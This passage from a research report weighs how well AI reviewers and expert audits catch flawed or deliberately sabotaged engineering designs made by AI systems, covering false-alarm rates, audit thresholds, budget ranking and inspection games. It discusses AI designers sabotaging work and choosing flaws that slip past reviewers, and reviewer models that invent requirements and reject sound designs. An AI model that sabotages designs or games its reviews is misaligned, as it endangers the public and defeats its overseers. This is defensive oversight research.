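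Mahmud found three common reasons for false rejections. Models misapplied the rules of Verilog, invented requirements that were not in the specification, or flagged legal constructs as errors. Similar mistakes could affect reviews of physical designs, for instance if a reviewer insisted on a safety factor that the governing code does not require.

The wording of the request also affects how often models reject sound designs. Jin and Chen (2026) found in *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* that models often reject correct software too, and that asking for an explanation and a repair can sharply increase false rejections while reducing missed bugs. Mahmud got the opposite result by telling models to trace the circuit's behaviour and give their reasons before the verdict. GPT-4.1's false rejections fell from 59% to 19%, but its missed bugs rose from 2% to 9%. Its overall accuracy rose from 70%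 to 86%, but accuracy counts a missed bug and a false rejection equally, and the change would do more harm than good if the missed bugs were dangerous enough.

The test also suggests that artificial bugs are too easy to catch. For 42 of the designs, Mahmud had both a real bug written by a language model and an artificial one made by changing a single detail, such as swapping an operator. The twelve models missed the real bugs 28 of 504 times (5.6%) and the artificial ones 9 of 504 times (1.8%). False rejection rates were nearly the same, at 22% and 21%, because the correct modules were the same. The artificial bugs were probably easier to catch because a swapped operator stands out, whereas a faulty module written by a language model looks right as a whole. A saboteur would presumably want a design to look right too, so a catch rate based on simple artificial bugs may be too high.

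Models sometimes correctly called a module buggy but gave a false reason. Mahmud had two models check the explanations for all 1,309 correct "buggy" verdicts, with a third settling disagreements. About 94% named the real defect, but 50 described a defect that did not exist. A person checked those 50 and agreed on 48. In one module, the reset did not wait for the clock as the specification required. GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.4 both rejected the module but blamed a legal construct elsewhere. Llama 3.3 70B rejected 74% of the buggy modules but gave the right reason for only 41%.

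These modules were 6 to 134 lines long, and the test did not include stronger models such as GPT-6 Astra. The percentages may therefore be poor estimates for the best current reviewers or for a full set of bridge drawings.

### When sabotage is rare

Half the modules in Mahmud's test were buggy. In real work, sabotaged designs would probably be a much smaller share, and this changes what a flag means. If a share *s* of designs is sabotaged, and a review has a catch rate *t* and a false-positive rate *f*, then

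share of flags that are true = s·t / (s·t + (1 − s)·f)

Suppose 1% of designs are sabotaged and the review has a catch rate of 51% and a false-positive rate of 31%, as Shenoy and colleagues' auditors did at one threshold. Among 10,000 designs, the expected results are:

| | Sabotaged | Sound |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 51 | 3,069 |
| Passed | 49 | 6,831 |

Of the 3,120 flags, 51 are correct, so there are about 60 false alarms for every sabotaged design caught. A flag raises the chance of sabotage only from 1% to 1.6%, and a pass lowers it only to 0.7%.

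The 1% rate is an assumption, since nobody knows how often AI systems will sabotage designs. If the rate were 10%, about 15% of the flags would be correct. The auditors might also raise fewer alarms if they expected sabotage in one project out of a hundred instead of in half of them.

A flag multiplies the odds of sabotage by t/f, which is about 1.65 for these auditors and 1.67 for GPT-4.1 in the chip test. GPT-4.1 caught 98% of the bugs, but it rejected so many correct modules that its flags would be no more informative than the auditors'. For Claude Haiku 5.5 the ratio is 55, so about 36% of its flags would be correct at the same 1% rate of sabotage.

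*What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026) subtracts the false-alarm rate from the catch rate, so a reviewer who flags everything scores zero. GPT-4.1 would score 39 percentage points and the auditors 20. GPT-4.1 scores higher because its passes are more reassuring, as a design it passed would have only about a 0.04% chance of containing sabotage. The score doesn't show whether an organisation can rely on the flags, the passes or both.

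In this field, a published "false-positive rate" is often the share of *flags* that are false rather than the share of *sound designs* that a review flags, so readers need to check which one a study reports. The Tencent study's 76% false-positive rate, for example, is the share of alarms that were false. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* also divides false flags by all flags, so its rate can rise even when the number of false flags falls. When GPT-5.5 reviewed unaltered machine learning papers with a more structured prompt, its false flags fell from 12 to 9, but its total flags fell from 131 to 69, so the reported rate rose from 9% to 13%.

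### Alarms from many components

A design with many parts gives a reviewer many chances to raise a false alarm. Suppose a reviewer checks 50 components and wrongly flags each sound one 2% of the time. If the errors are independent, a sound design has a 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or 64%, chance of getting at least one false flag. To keep that chance below 5%, the false-flag rate per component would have to be about 0.1%.

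A reviewer can therefore score very well on single components and still be nearly useless for telling sabotaged designs from sound ones. Suppose 1% of designs have one sabotaged component, and the reviewer flags 95% of sabotaged components. About 98% of the sabotaged designs would get at least one flag, but so would 64% of the sound ones. Only 1.5% of flagged designs would be sabotaged, about the same share as for the research auditors.

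The errors probably aren't independent. If a reviewer misunderstands a convention that the designer used throughout, false flags will cluster in that design. In the extreme case, the reviewer wrongly flags all 50 components in 2% of sound designs and none in the others. The average is still one false flag per sound design, but far fewer designs are affected, and one audit might clear all 50 flags. Evaluators should therefore measure the false-positive rate on complete designs instead of calculating it from single components.

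The false-alarm rate can also differ between kinds of check. *Two Truths and A Lie?* (2026) tested how well language models judge the quality of written requirements. The models raised no false alarms when judging whether a requirement was correct or appropriate. They raised the most when judging conformance, and that rate also varied widely between runs. An organisation with a similar reviewer could remove many false alarms by improving or dropping the worst check.

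Repeating the same review is less likely to help. When Mahmud had three models judge every module five times and took the majority verdict, accuracy stayed the same or fell slightly, because the five verdicts agreed on 93% to 94% of modules. Combining different models looks more promising. Claude Haiku 5.5 alone rejected 2 of the 114 correct modules and missed 4 bugs. Rejecting a module only when Gemini 3.1 Pro also rejected it cut false rejections to 1 without missing any more bugs, though a difference of one module could be luck.

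### A threshold that depends on severity

Whether a doubtful design is worth auditing depends on how much harm a missed flaw would do. Let *p* be the chance that the design is flawed, given everything the review found. Let *L* be the severity of the suspected flaw (the expected loss if it is missed), *c* the cost of an audit, and *d* the chance that the audit finds the flaw.

Without an audit, the expected loss is pL. With one, the organisation pays c and still faces a loss of p(1 − d)L from flaws that the audit misses. The audit is worthwhile when

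c + p(1 − d)L < pL, which means p > c/(L·d)

In these invented examples, costs and losses are in expert-days:

| Design | Audit cost | Loss | Threshold if the audit always finds the flaw | Threshold if it finds the flaw half the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pressure vessel | 10 | 1,000 | 1% | 2% |
| Control logic | 4 | 100 | 4% | 8% |
| Bracket | 1 | 1 | 100% | Never worth auditing |

An estimated 3% chance of a flaw justifies auditing the pressure vessel but not the control logic. The bracket isn't worth auditing even if it is almost certainly flawed, because the audit costs as much as the failure.

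Even when only 1.6% of flagged designs are flawed, auditing them all can be worthwhile, depending on the type of design. If the 10,000 designs in the earlier example were all pressure vessels and audits never missed a flaw, auditing the 3,120 flagged designs would take 31,200 expert-days and prevent losses equivalent to 51,000. For control logic, the same audits would take 12,480 expert-days and prevent losses equivalent to only 5,100. If audits found only half the flaws, the threshold for pressure vessels would be 2%, which is above 1.6%, so auditing the flagged vessels would no longer be worthwhile.

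Manufacturing and medicine have older versions of this rule. *Acceptance Sampling In The Age Of Low PPM Defectives* (2017) describes a criterion that the quality expert W. E. Deming published in 1986. Under it, a factory should inspect every incoming part if the defective share exceeds the cost of inspecting one part divided by the cost of accepting a defective one, and otherwise inspect none. This threshold equals c/(L·d) with d = 1. Papadakis stresses that the criterion assumes control charts monitor the process continuously and no batches come from periods when it was out of control. That assumption is unsafe for a designer who may choose when to sabotage. A review helps by giving each design its own value of p, so that the organisation can audit some designs and leave others.

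The medical version comes from Pauker and Kassirer. *The threshold model revisited* explains that a doctor should treat a patient when the probability of disease is above the threshold at which treating and not treating have equal expected value. That threshold is the harm of treating a healthy person divided by the sum of that harm and the net benefit of treating a sick one. For an audit, the harm to a sound design is c and the net benefit for a flawed one is L·d − c. These add up to L·d, so the threshold is again c/(L·d).

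The simple rule counts only the audit itself as the cost of a false alarm. If the auditor may also wrongly condemn a sound design, with probability *a*, and the delay and redesign then cost *R*, the threshold becomes

p > (c + aR) / (dL + aR)

With a = 10% and R = 50 expert-days, the pressure vessel's threshold rises from 1% to 1.5%, and the control logic's rises from 4% to 8.6%. False alarms that survive an audit therefore matter more for designs with moderate consequences, because the potential loss to weigh against them is smaller.

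The hardest quantity to estimate is probably p, because a reviewer's suspicion score isn't necessarily a probability. Gemma 4 31B reported full confidence on 224 of the 228 chip modules but judged only 79% of them correctly. Scores also depend on how common the reviewer thinks sabotage is. If a well-calibrated reviewer assumes that half of all designs are sabotaged and reports 54% for a particular design, the evidence in that design multiplies the odds of sabotage by about 1.17. If the true share is 1%, the same evidence supports a probability of only 1.2%. Anyone who compared the original 54% with the thresholds in the table would audit far too many designs.

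### Honest errors in the sound set

A design without sabotage can still contain an honest error, and a reviewer who finds it may get no credit. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026), which planted errors in 30 documents, counts a correct report of any defect that was already in them as a false positive.

Such cases can account for most of the apparent false alarms. *Eval-Pair Matrix* (2026) tested whether language models could spot a planted false claim in answers based on source documents. People reread 25 answers that a model had flagged even though they avoided the planted claim. None was clearly a false alarm: 22 contained another real error that the model had found, 2 had the wrong label and 1 was unclear. *Beyond LLM Judge* (2026) ran numerical checks on mathematical statements translated into formal language. In one collection, all 41 statements that the checks flagged but the answer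 key labelled "correct" had real defects, as did 8 of 12 in another. Dong (2026), in *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit*, also found real defects in 8 of 12 flagged items that were supposed to be clean.

Mahmud's chip test also has a mislabelled module. All twelve models were right to reject one module labelled "correct", which had passed its tests but whose output differs from its specification for one combination of inputs. It accounts for one of Claude Haiku 5.5's two false rejections, and for the only one that remained when a rejection also required Gemini 3.1 Pro's agreement. Other modules were wrongly labelled "buggy". Mahmud removed six of the original 120 pairs because the "buggy" module failed only through quirks of the simulator. Those six pairs had produced half of the apparent missed bugs.

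Whether flagging an honest error is a false alarm depends on what the organisation will do with the flag. If it wants to keep dangerous designs from being built, the flag is correct, whatever caused the error. If it wants to decide whether to trust the AI system with further work, treating the error as sabotage is a false alarm, and possibly an expensive one. Evaluators can report two false-positive rates, one for designs with no flaw at all and one for designs with no deliberate flaw.

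The audit threshold should be based on the chance of any flaw, since an audit can prevent the loss whether the flaw is sabotage or an honest error. Suppose 1% of designs are sabotaged, another 10% contain an honest error, and the review catches 51% of each while also flagging 31% of sound designs. About 1.5% of flagged designs are then sabotaged, but 17% have a real flaw. Many audits that seem wasteful when only sabotage is counted are therefore worthwhile, at least if the honest errors are serious.

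Experts need to examine every flagged design in the sound set to determine which flags are false. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* has a panel classify such flags and counts only the clearly false ones as false positives, with ambiguous cases listed separately. In the example at the start of this report, the review flagged 16 of 160 sound designs, a false-positive rate of 10%. If experts found honest errors in 6 of the 16, those 6 would no longer count as sound designs, and the rate would fall to 10 out of 154, or 6.5%.

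That correction can only favour the reviewer, because it leaves out honest errors in the 144 designs that passed. Experts should therefore examine a random sample of those too, without knowing which designs the review flagged. *Eval-Pair Matrix* included a check of this kind, in which people reread 31 answers the model had passed and found no missed errors. With only 31 answers, the true share of passed answers containing errors could still be as high as about 10%.

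Honest errors that the review catches should not go into the severity-weighted catch rate, because evaluators don't know the total weight of all the honest errors in the designs. It seems better to list the caught errors separately with their severities, since finding an accidental flaw that could bring down a bridge is valuable even in a test for sabotage.

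## Spending a limited number of expert audits

An organisation may have more suspicious designs than its experts have time to audit. The threshold in "False alarms on sound designs" determines whether a single audit is worth its cost, but not which designs to audit first.

### Loss averted per expert-day

Experts' time does the most good where each day prevents the largest expected loss:

loss averted per day = p·L·d / c

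As before, p is the chance of a flaw, L is its severity, d is the chance that the audit finds it, and c is the number of expert-days the audit takes. The formula assumes that engineers repair whatever the audit finds.

Suppose three designs are waiting, and an audit always finds the flaw if there is one (d = 1):

| Design | Chance of a flaw | Severity | Audit time | Loss averted | Loss averted per day |
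|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bracket | 10% | 1 | 1 day | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Pressure vessel | 1% | 1,000 | 10 days | 10 | 1.0 |
| Control logic | 2% | 100 | 4 days | 2 | 0.5 |

The bracket is the most suspicious design but the least useful to audit. If the experts have 10 days and choose by suspicion alone, they audit the bracket and then the control logic. Together these audits take 5 days and avert a loss of 2.1, and the 5 days left are too few to finish the vessel. Auditing only the vessel would avert a loss of 10.

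If the severities are in expert-days, an audit is worth the experts' time only if it reaches 1.0 per day. The vessel's audit only just does, and the other two don't. The order still matters if the organisation has already paid for the experts and has no better use for their time.

Ranking designs takes less information than deciding whether an audit is worth doing. When flaws are rare, halving the assumed flaw rate for every type of design roughly halves every p and leaves the order much the same. Overestimating all the severities, or all the audit times, by the same factor doesn't change the order.

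Errors that affect one type of design more than another can change the ranking. If a vessel audit finds the flaw only 40% of the time, the vessel's figure falls from 1.0 to 0.4 per day, below the control logic's 0.5. A designer who knows a fixed ranking can also predict which designs will escape audit. "When the designer chooses the flaw" addresses this problem with random audits.

The ranking can also help set the budget. If the experts auditing a large batch run out of time among designs worth 3 per day, one more expert-day would avert a loss of about 3.

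### Audits that don't fit the budget

Auditing designs in ranked order can go wrong when a single audit uses much of the budget. If vessel audits find 40% of flaws, the control logic ranks first, and auditing it takes 4 of the 10 days. The 6 days left are too few to audit the vessel, so the experts audit the bracket instead and avert 2.1 in total. Auditing only the vessel would avert 4.

With three designs, the experts can compare all seven possible selections. For a longer list, they can choose either the ranked selection or the single audit that averts the largest loss, whichever averts more. If every audit would fit the budget on its own, this achieves at least half of the best possible total, because the ranked selection and the first audit that didn't fit would together avert at least as much as the best selection. When each audit takes only a small part of the budget, the ranked selection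 alone comes very close to the best total.

Another option is to do part of an audit. *A model and sensitivity analysis of the quality economics of defect-detection techniques* (2016), which deals with software, assumes that the chance of finding a defect rises linearly with time spent. On that assumption, 4 days on the control logic and 6 on the vessel would avert 2 + 2.4, or 4.4. But the Australian engineers who checked wind-load calculations found few errors at first, so a vessel audit that stopped after 6 days could easily find much less than 60% of what a full audit would.

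Audits can also share work. *Retrospective Open-Vocabulary Memory for Long-Term Object Search* (2026), a study of robots looking for objects, ranks places to look by probability of success per unit of effort. It notes that this order is exactly optimal only under certain assumptions, including that the effort a look takes doesn't depend on earlier looks. Two designs that use the same computer model break this assumption, because experts who have checked the model for one design will need less time for the other, so it makes sense to rank such designs as a group.

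### A test the ranking lost

In one software experiment, a ranking of this kind did worse than much simpler rules. Nasir, Shah and Alam (2026), in *A Leakage-Safe, Cost-Aware Regression Testing Methodology for the Quantum Transpiler*, worked with a compiler that adapts programs to run on quantum computers. They introduced nine faults, one at a time, and compared ways to order 116 tests. The slowest test took almost 10,000 times as long as the fastest.

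The risk-based method multiplied scores for how likely a test was to find a fault and how much the fault would matter, then divided by the resources the test used. It also favoured tests unlike those it had already chosen. On a scale from 0 (never finds the fault) to 1 (finds it using almost no resources), it averaged 0.72, while random order averaged 0.82. The best method, which covered each combination of circuit type and hardware layout using as few resources as possible, averaged 0.87.

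Nine faults are too few for precise averages, and the risk-based method did badly on only two faults that the other methods caught. In both cases it ran tests it rated high-impact before the cheap test that would have found the fault. Removing the impact score raised the method's average only slightly, to 0.725, while removing the cost lowered it to 0.70. Nasir and colleagues then tried ranking tests by variety first and cost second, using severity only to break ties. On 19 faults, including the original nine, the new method scored 0.88, the same as the best simple rule, while the original method scored 0.77.

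The experiment gives little reason to ignore severity in engineering audits. Its score counted every fault equally, so a method that gave up easy catches to look for severe faults got no credit. The impact scores were also rough, because they depended on the circuit in the test and not on the fault itself. Still, the results suggest that multiplying several rough scores can do worse than using the best one alone, and that it helps to audit a varied set of designs. If ten vessels rely on the same calculation method, auditing all ten may find the same flaw ten times.

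### Scoring the order of audits

Evaluators who have seeded the flaws can score how early a given order of audits would find the severe ones. Software testers have a measure for this called APFDc, the "cost-cognizant" average percentage of faults detected. Elbaum, Malishevsky and Rothermel (2001) introduced it in *Incorporating Varying Test Costs and Fault Severities into Test Case Prioritization*, because their earlier measure, APFD, applied only when all tests cost the same and all faults were equally severe. For audits, the formula is

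APFDc = Σᵢ fᵢ·rᵢ / (T × Σᵢ fᵢ)

Here fᵢ is the severity of flaw *i* and T is the total time for all the audits. The remaining time, rᵢ, is half the time for the audit that first finds flaw *i*, plus the time for all later audits. The score is therefore the severity-weighted average share of audit time remaining when the experts find a flaw.

Suppose each of the three designs has one flaw and the audits always find it. The audits take 15 days in total, and the severities add up to 1,101, so the denominator is 16,515.

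| Order of audits | Vessel | Control logic | Bracket | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vessel, control logic, bracket | 1,000 × 10 | 100 × 3 | 1 × 0.5 | 0.62 |
| Bracket, control logic, vessel | 1,000 × 5 | 100 × 12 | 1 × 14.5 | 0.38 |

The first order is the best possible, but it scores only 0.62 because the vessel's audit takes 10 of the 15 days and the formula counts its flaw as found halfway through that audit. When each audit finds its own flaw, the scores of any order and its reverse add up to 1, so a random order averages 0.5. The best achievable score depends on the designs, so evaluators should compare scores only between orders of the same designs.

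If the three flaws had equal severities, the first order would score 0.30 and the second 0.70, and the bracket would go first. Later software studies have often assumed equal severities. *Assessing Test Case Prioritization on Real Faults and Mutants* (2018) did so because there was no clearly defined or widely used way to estimate severity. *Regression Test Case Prioritization by Code Combinations Coverage* (2020) did so because severity is difficult to estimate, and *Scalable and Accurate Test Case Prioritization in Continuous Integration Contexts* (2021) did so because its data didn't include severities. A systematic review, *Test Case Selection and Prioritization Using Machine Learning* (2021), found that, of the studies it covered, the two that used APFDc both assumed equal severities.

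Even when all faults are equally severe, APFDc accounts for test cost, which can change how methods compare. *How Do Static and Dynamic Test Case Prioritization Techniques Perform* (Luo, Moran and colleagues, 2018) compared ways of ordering tests for 58 Java programs. APFD and APFDc tended to agree when the methods ordered whole groups of tests, but not when they ordered individual tests.

*EduPluginBench* (2026), which tests reviews of AI-generated educational software, assigns a severity weight to each family of defect in advance and measures how much of the total weight gets through the review. A separate measure adds up the severity of the defective items still unfinished when the last item arrives, which would suit a queue of designs waiting for audit.

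APFDc is calculated as if the experts eventually complete every audit. When the budget is fixed, the severity-weighted catch rate when it runs out is easier to interpret. After 10 days, experts following the first order have caught 1,000 of the 1,101, or 91%, compared with 101, or 9%, for the second. Repeating this calculation with larger and smaller budgets gives points for the curve in "Plotting safety against usefulness". Neither score counts false alarms.

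### A second audit or a new design

An audit that finds nothing may have missed a flaw, so the experts have to choose between looking again and moving on. If each audit independently finds the flaw with probability d, the value of the *m*th audit of a design, as seen before any audits begin, is

loss averted per day by audit *m* = p·L·(1 − d)^(m−1)·d / c

The factor (1 − d)^(m−1) is the chance that all the earlier audits missed the flaw.

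The formula is closely related to a result in search theory. In *A Review of Minimum Cost Box Searching Games*, Lidbetter (2025) describes an object hidden in one of several boxes, where each box takes a known time to search and a search may miss the object. Blackwell and Black independently worked out the best search order in the 1960s. At each step, the searcher divides each box's chance of success on the next look by the time that look takes, then searches the box with the highest result. The audit formula also multiplies by severity.

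The box problem has exactly one object, and the searcher continues until finding it. A batch of designs may contain several flaws or none, and the budget may run out before the search is complete. The formula still gives the right ranking, except when audits don't fit neatly into the budget, because the losses averted in different designs add up.

With vessel audits that find 40% of flaws and audits of the other designs that never miss, the order is:

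| Audit | Loss averted per day |
|---|---|
| Control logic, first audit | 0.50 |
| Vessel, first audit | 0.40 |
| Vessel, second audit | 0.24 |
| Vessel, third audit | 0.14 |
| Bracket, first audit | 0.10 |
| Vessel, fourth audit | 0.09 |

The vessel should therefore get three audits before the bracket gets one.

If two designs differ only in severity, a second audit of the more severe one is better than a first audit of the other when the ratio of their severities is above 1/(1 − d), where d is the share of flaws an audit finds. This threshold is 2 if audits find half the flaws and 10 if they find 90%. If severity rises tenfold from one class to the next and audits find half the flaws, a design in the higher class should get four audits before a similar design in the class below gets one. This policy seems extreme, and it depends heavily on the assumption that each audit is independent of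 the earlier ones.

### How much repeated looks add

Repeated AI readings of the same work add much less than independent audits would. In November 2026, Dong reported having an AI auditor read 110 defective programs and 150 correct ones eight times each. Another AI model had written the defective programs, which passed the tests it could see but failed hidden ones, so their flaws were probably harder to spot than average. A single reading flagged 10.7% of the defective programs. Over all eight readings, 30.0% of the defective programs and 16.0% of the correct ones were flagged at least once.

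If every reading had an independent 10.7% chance of catching each flaw, eight readings would have caught about 60%. They probably fell short because the auditor catches the same easy flaws repeatedly and almost never catches others. The eighth reading still added 1.9 percentage points, but independence would predict 4.8. Evaluators can allow for this by having several auditors examine the same seeded flaws and measuring how much each extra audit adds, instead of calculating it from d.

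Extra readings also raise more false alarms. Dong's auditor gained about 1.7 percentage points of recall for each extra point in its false positive rate, which implies that a single reading flagged about 4.5% of the correct programs. A flag from one reading therefore multiplies the odds of a flaw by about 2.4, while a flag from any of eight readings multiplies them by about 1.9.

Suppose these rates applied to engineering designs, 1% of which were flawed, and an expert spent a day on each flag. Going from one reading to eight would produce about 60 more flags for each additional flawed design it caught. Even if the experts never missed a flaw, the extra readings would be worthwhile only if the average loss from a missed flaw exceeded about 60 expert-days.

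Switching to a better auditor may catch more defects than adding readings by the same one. With four readings each, GPT-6 Astra caught about 11 percentage points more of the defective programs than Dong's original auditor, at a similar false-positive rate. Another AI auditor, whose settings made its answers nearly identical each time, gained less than 2 points between its first reading and its eighth. Pooling all 20 readings from the three auditors raised the share of defective programs caught to 48.2%, but the pooled readings also flagged 36.0% of the correct programs.

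The 20 readings missed 57 of the 110 defective programs. Two AI raters judged that in 44 of those cases the specification didn't settle what the program should do. Rereading the same documents is unlikely to help with a flaw like that. In an engineering project, the expert might have to ask the client what the design is supposed to withstand.

Using a different method for the second look seems more promising. Dong also tested an AI auditor and a set of programmed checks on 140 tables of scientific data with planted faults. The auditor flagged 65 of the tables and the checks flagged 92. Together they flagged 112, or 80%, compared with about 82% expected from two independent methods with the same catch rates. The combination flagged only 4 of 140 clean tables.

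*Simulation of Human Error in Reinforced Concrete Design* (Stewart, 1992) shows how a first check changes which errors remain. Stewart simulated an engineer designing a concrete beam and repeating any step whose result looked unreasonable. This cut the average number of errors per design from 0.285 to 0.076. It removed about 87% of the calculation errors but only 30% of the values misread from tables, probably because a misread value is usually a neighbouring one and looks plausible. Misread values made up nearly half of the remaining errors. An expert who looked up the table values again could find many errors that another check for unreasonable results would miss.

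### When a structure needs an independent check

In *Optimization of Structural Design Checking*, Stewart and Melchers (1989) modelled the design of a steel rafter for a portal frame, a common type of building frame, to find how much checking gave the highest expected utility. They took into account whether the designer was insured. The best strategy was thorough self-checking plus an overview check of the finished design. If failure would be catastrophic, the design also needed one independent check.

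This agrees with the loss-averted formula. An independent check of a rafter takes about the same time whatever is underneath, but the loss the check could prevent varies widely. Suppose the first two checks leave a 1% chance of a serious error, and a third, independent check takes 5 expert-days and finds 80% of such errors. The third check is worthwhile if a failure would cause a loss equivalent to more than 5 / (0.01 × 0.8), or 625 expert-days.

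The strategy relies on self-checking, which doesn't protect against a designer who put the flaw in on purpose. If the chance of a serious flaw after the overview check were 3% instead of 1%, the independent check would be worthwhile for losses above about 208 expert-days. An organisation that doesn't trust the AI system producing its designs should therefore require independent checks for less dangerous structures too.

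In a related simulation, *Error control in member design*, Stewart and Melchers found that two separate checks were often enough to nearly eliminate structural failures caused by human error. Checks with efficiencies between 0.6 and 0.9 worked best. If efficiency means the share of errors that a check finds, two independent checks would leave 16% of the errors at an efficiency of 0.6 and 1% at 0.9. The less efficient checks presumably worked well because many of the errors they missed were too small to bring down the frame.

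All these models depend on estimates of how people make and catch errors. In *The choice of optimal checking strategies for error control in structural engineering*, Nessim and Jordaan (1989) also calculated the best level of checking effort from a given efficiency. Stewart notes that Nessim and Jordaan chose the assumptions of an earlier model arbitrarily, to illustrate their method. In Stewart's view, simulations like these give only an indication of the true effect of human error but are particularly useful for comparing ways to control it.

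### What an expert audit costs

Published hours or fees for expert audits of engineering designs are hard to find, so organisations will probably have to measure their own. The software model that assumed straight-line progress divides the cost of looking for defects into set-up, execution and removal. For an engineering audit, set-up would include reading the package and getting the designer's computer models to run. Execution would be the examination, and removal would be repairing whatever the experts find.

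Set-up time affects who should do a second audit. Suppose 3 of the vessel's 10 audit days are spent on set-up. The same expert could do the second audit in 7 days, which would raise the loss averted from 0.24 to 0.34 per day if that expert were as likely as a new one to find the flaw. But an expert who has already missed a flaw may well miss it again. If their chance of finding it were 20% instead of 40%, the loss averted would be only 0.17 per day, and a new expert would avert more loss per day despite needing 3 extra days.

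The budget should also allow for checking repairs. Dong had an AI model from a different company review the report on each study, and approval took 3 to 21 rounds. For the main study of repeated readings and eight others, the second-to-last round still found substantive problems. Some were new mistakes introduced by the corrections. An engineering repair can also introduce new mistakes, so an audit that finds something may lead to another audit.

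The potential loss is harder to estimate than the experts' hours. *A literature survey of the quality economics of defect-detection techniques* (2016) calls the cost of a software fault's effects probably the hardest figure to obtain, partly because companies often keep it secret to protect their reputations. It recommends severity levels as the best substitute, but someone still has to estimate the cost of each level.

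In the original three-design example, the vessel would still rank first if its audit took almost twice as long as expected. A pilot with a few timed audits of each type of design should give estimates at least that accurate. But if the vessel's severity were 100 instead of 1,000, its figure would fall to 0.1 per day, the same as the bracket's. Experts could easily disagree by that much about severity, so improving the severity estimates may improve the ranking more than measuring audit hours more precisely.

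## When the designer chooses the flaw

A severity-weighted catch rate averages over the mix of flaws in the test. This works fairly well for honest errors, because past projects can supply a realistic mix, but a saboteur chooses which kind of flaw occurs. If reviewers catch 95% of all seeded flaws but almost none of one kind, and every sabotaged design contains that kind, the 95% rate does not indicate how well the review protects against sabotage.

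Avenhaus and Krieger (2020), in *Inspection Games over Time*, similarly separate inspections for rule-breaking from quality control and the prevention of random accidents, where no adversary acts strategically. The distinction also affects where to spend money. Golany, Kaplan and colleagues (2009), in *Nature plays with dice*, worked out how to divide a limited budget among sites that need protection. The best policy against chance events is to concentrate the money where it has the most impact, while the best policy against a deliberate attacker is to spread it to reduce the possible damage at the most vulnerable sites.

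### Why past results can mislead

Attackers can make a record of past attacks misleading because they chose what to attempt. Brown and Cox (2011), in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*, give an invented record of successful attacks of two types:

| | First type | Second type |
|---|---|---|
| Elite attackers | 500 of 1,000 (50%) | 10 of 11 (91%) |
| Ordinary attackers | 5 of 100 (5%) | 100 of 1,000 (10%) |
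| All attackers | 505 of 1,100 (46%) | 110 of 1,011 (11%) |

The second type of attack works about twice as often as the first for both groups. It looks weak in the bottom row only because the elite attackers rarely tried it. A defender who sees only that row would strengthen protection against the first type. If the new protection pushed attackers towards the second type, a larger share of attacks would succeed.

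Catch rates could mislead in the same way if one AI system made most flaws of one kind and a less capable system made most flaws of another. Evaluators should therefore record who or what made each seeded flaw and compare catch rates for different kinds of flaw within each source.

Some field evidence suggests that people change their methods when audits increase. *Monitoring Corruption* (Olken, 2007) studied 608 Indonesian villages that were each about to build a road. Before construction, officials in randomly chosen villages learned that government auditors would certainly examine their project, compared with the usual chance of about 4%. Engineers later dug samples from each road to estimate its actual cost. According to J-PAL's *Combating Corruption in Community Development in Indonesia*, the audits reduced missing spending from 27.7% to 19.2%. But officials in the audited villages also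 gave more project jobs to their relatives, which is harder for an audit to detect. Olken treats this as suggestive evidence that one form of corruption can replace another. Measuring only the missing money would overstate what the audits achieved.

### The worst-case score

The worst-case score is the largest expected loss that a saboteur could cause by choosing one class of flaw:

worst-case score = largest value, over all classes, of severity × miss rate

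The miss rate is one minus the catch rate for the class. Reviewer A, in the invented example from "Turning severity into weights", missed all three catastrophic flaws, and reviewer B caught them all. With weights that rise tenfold from class to class, the calculation is:

| Class | Severity | A's miss rate | A's expected loss | B's miss rate | B's expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | 1 | 10% | 0.1 | 50% | 0.5 |
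| Major | 10 | 20% | 2 | 40% | 4 |
| Hazardous | 100 | 50% | 50 | 17% | 16.7 |
| Catastrophic | 1,000 | 100% | 1,000 | 0% | 0 |

A's worst-case score is 1,000 and B's is 16.7. The formula doesn't include the number of flaws in each class, so adding sixty easy flaws to the test can't improve either score. Only better performance in the weakest class can improve a score. If A learned to catch every minor, major and hazardous flaw, its plain catch rate would rise from 80% to 97%, but its worst-case score would still be 1,000.

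B's 16.7 depends on a catch rate of 100% for catastrophic flaws, measured on three flaws. The exact 95% interval for that catch rate goes down to 29%, so the miss rate could be as high as 71%. At that limit, B's expected loss from a catastrophic flaw is about 708, which becomes B's worst-case score. More testing would lower this figure, though slowly:

| Catastrophic flaws seeded, all caught | Upper limit on expected loss |
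|---|---|
| 3 | 708 |
| 10 | 308 |
| 30 | 116 |
| 59 | 61 |
| 220 | 16.6 |

B would have to catch about 220 catastrophic flaws without a miss before evaluators could be confident that hazardous flaws were the weaker point.

The score also depends on how evaluators divide flaws into classes. B missed two of the 12 hazardous flaws. If four of the 12 were omissions and both misses were among them, a separate class for hazardous omissions would have a miss rate of 50% and raise B's score from 16.7 to 50. Finer classes can expose a weakness that a broad class hides. They also leave fewer flaws in each class, which makes each miss rate less certain, and the highest of many uncertain estimates is likely to be too high. If each flaw is its own class, the score is the severity of the worst flaw missed. It therefore seems best to fix the classes before the review, using differences that a designer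 could plausibly exploit, such as the engineering discipline or whether the flaw is an omission.

A flaw's severity includes the chance that later tests will miss it. Flaw Y in "How severe a design flaw is", for example, had a severity of 5 with later tests and 500 without them. A saboteur who knew the tests might get past them more often than an average miss rate suggests, so evaluators can also calculate the worst-case score with no credit for later tests. A large difference between the two scores means the organisation relies heavily on tests that the designer may be able to predict.

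### Inspection games and audit games

Game theorists have studied how to inspect people who may try to avoid detection. Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir (2002), in *Inspection games*, trace the field to arms-control problems in the 1960s. They start from an ordinary statistical test, in which an inspector uses data to decide whether someone broke the rules. The test becomes a game because the inspected party can manipulate the data to hide a violation. The inspector must also use limited resources strategically.

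*Audit Games* (Blocki, Christin and colleagues, 2013) presents a version for organisations such as hospitals, where employees may look at patients' records without permission. The auditor can examine only one of several targets and chooses a probability of auditing each. The adversary learns these probabilities and attacks the target with the highest expected payoff. The auditor also sets a punishment for anyone the audit catches, but a harsher punishment does more harm to the auditor too, for example by making the workplace fearful.

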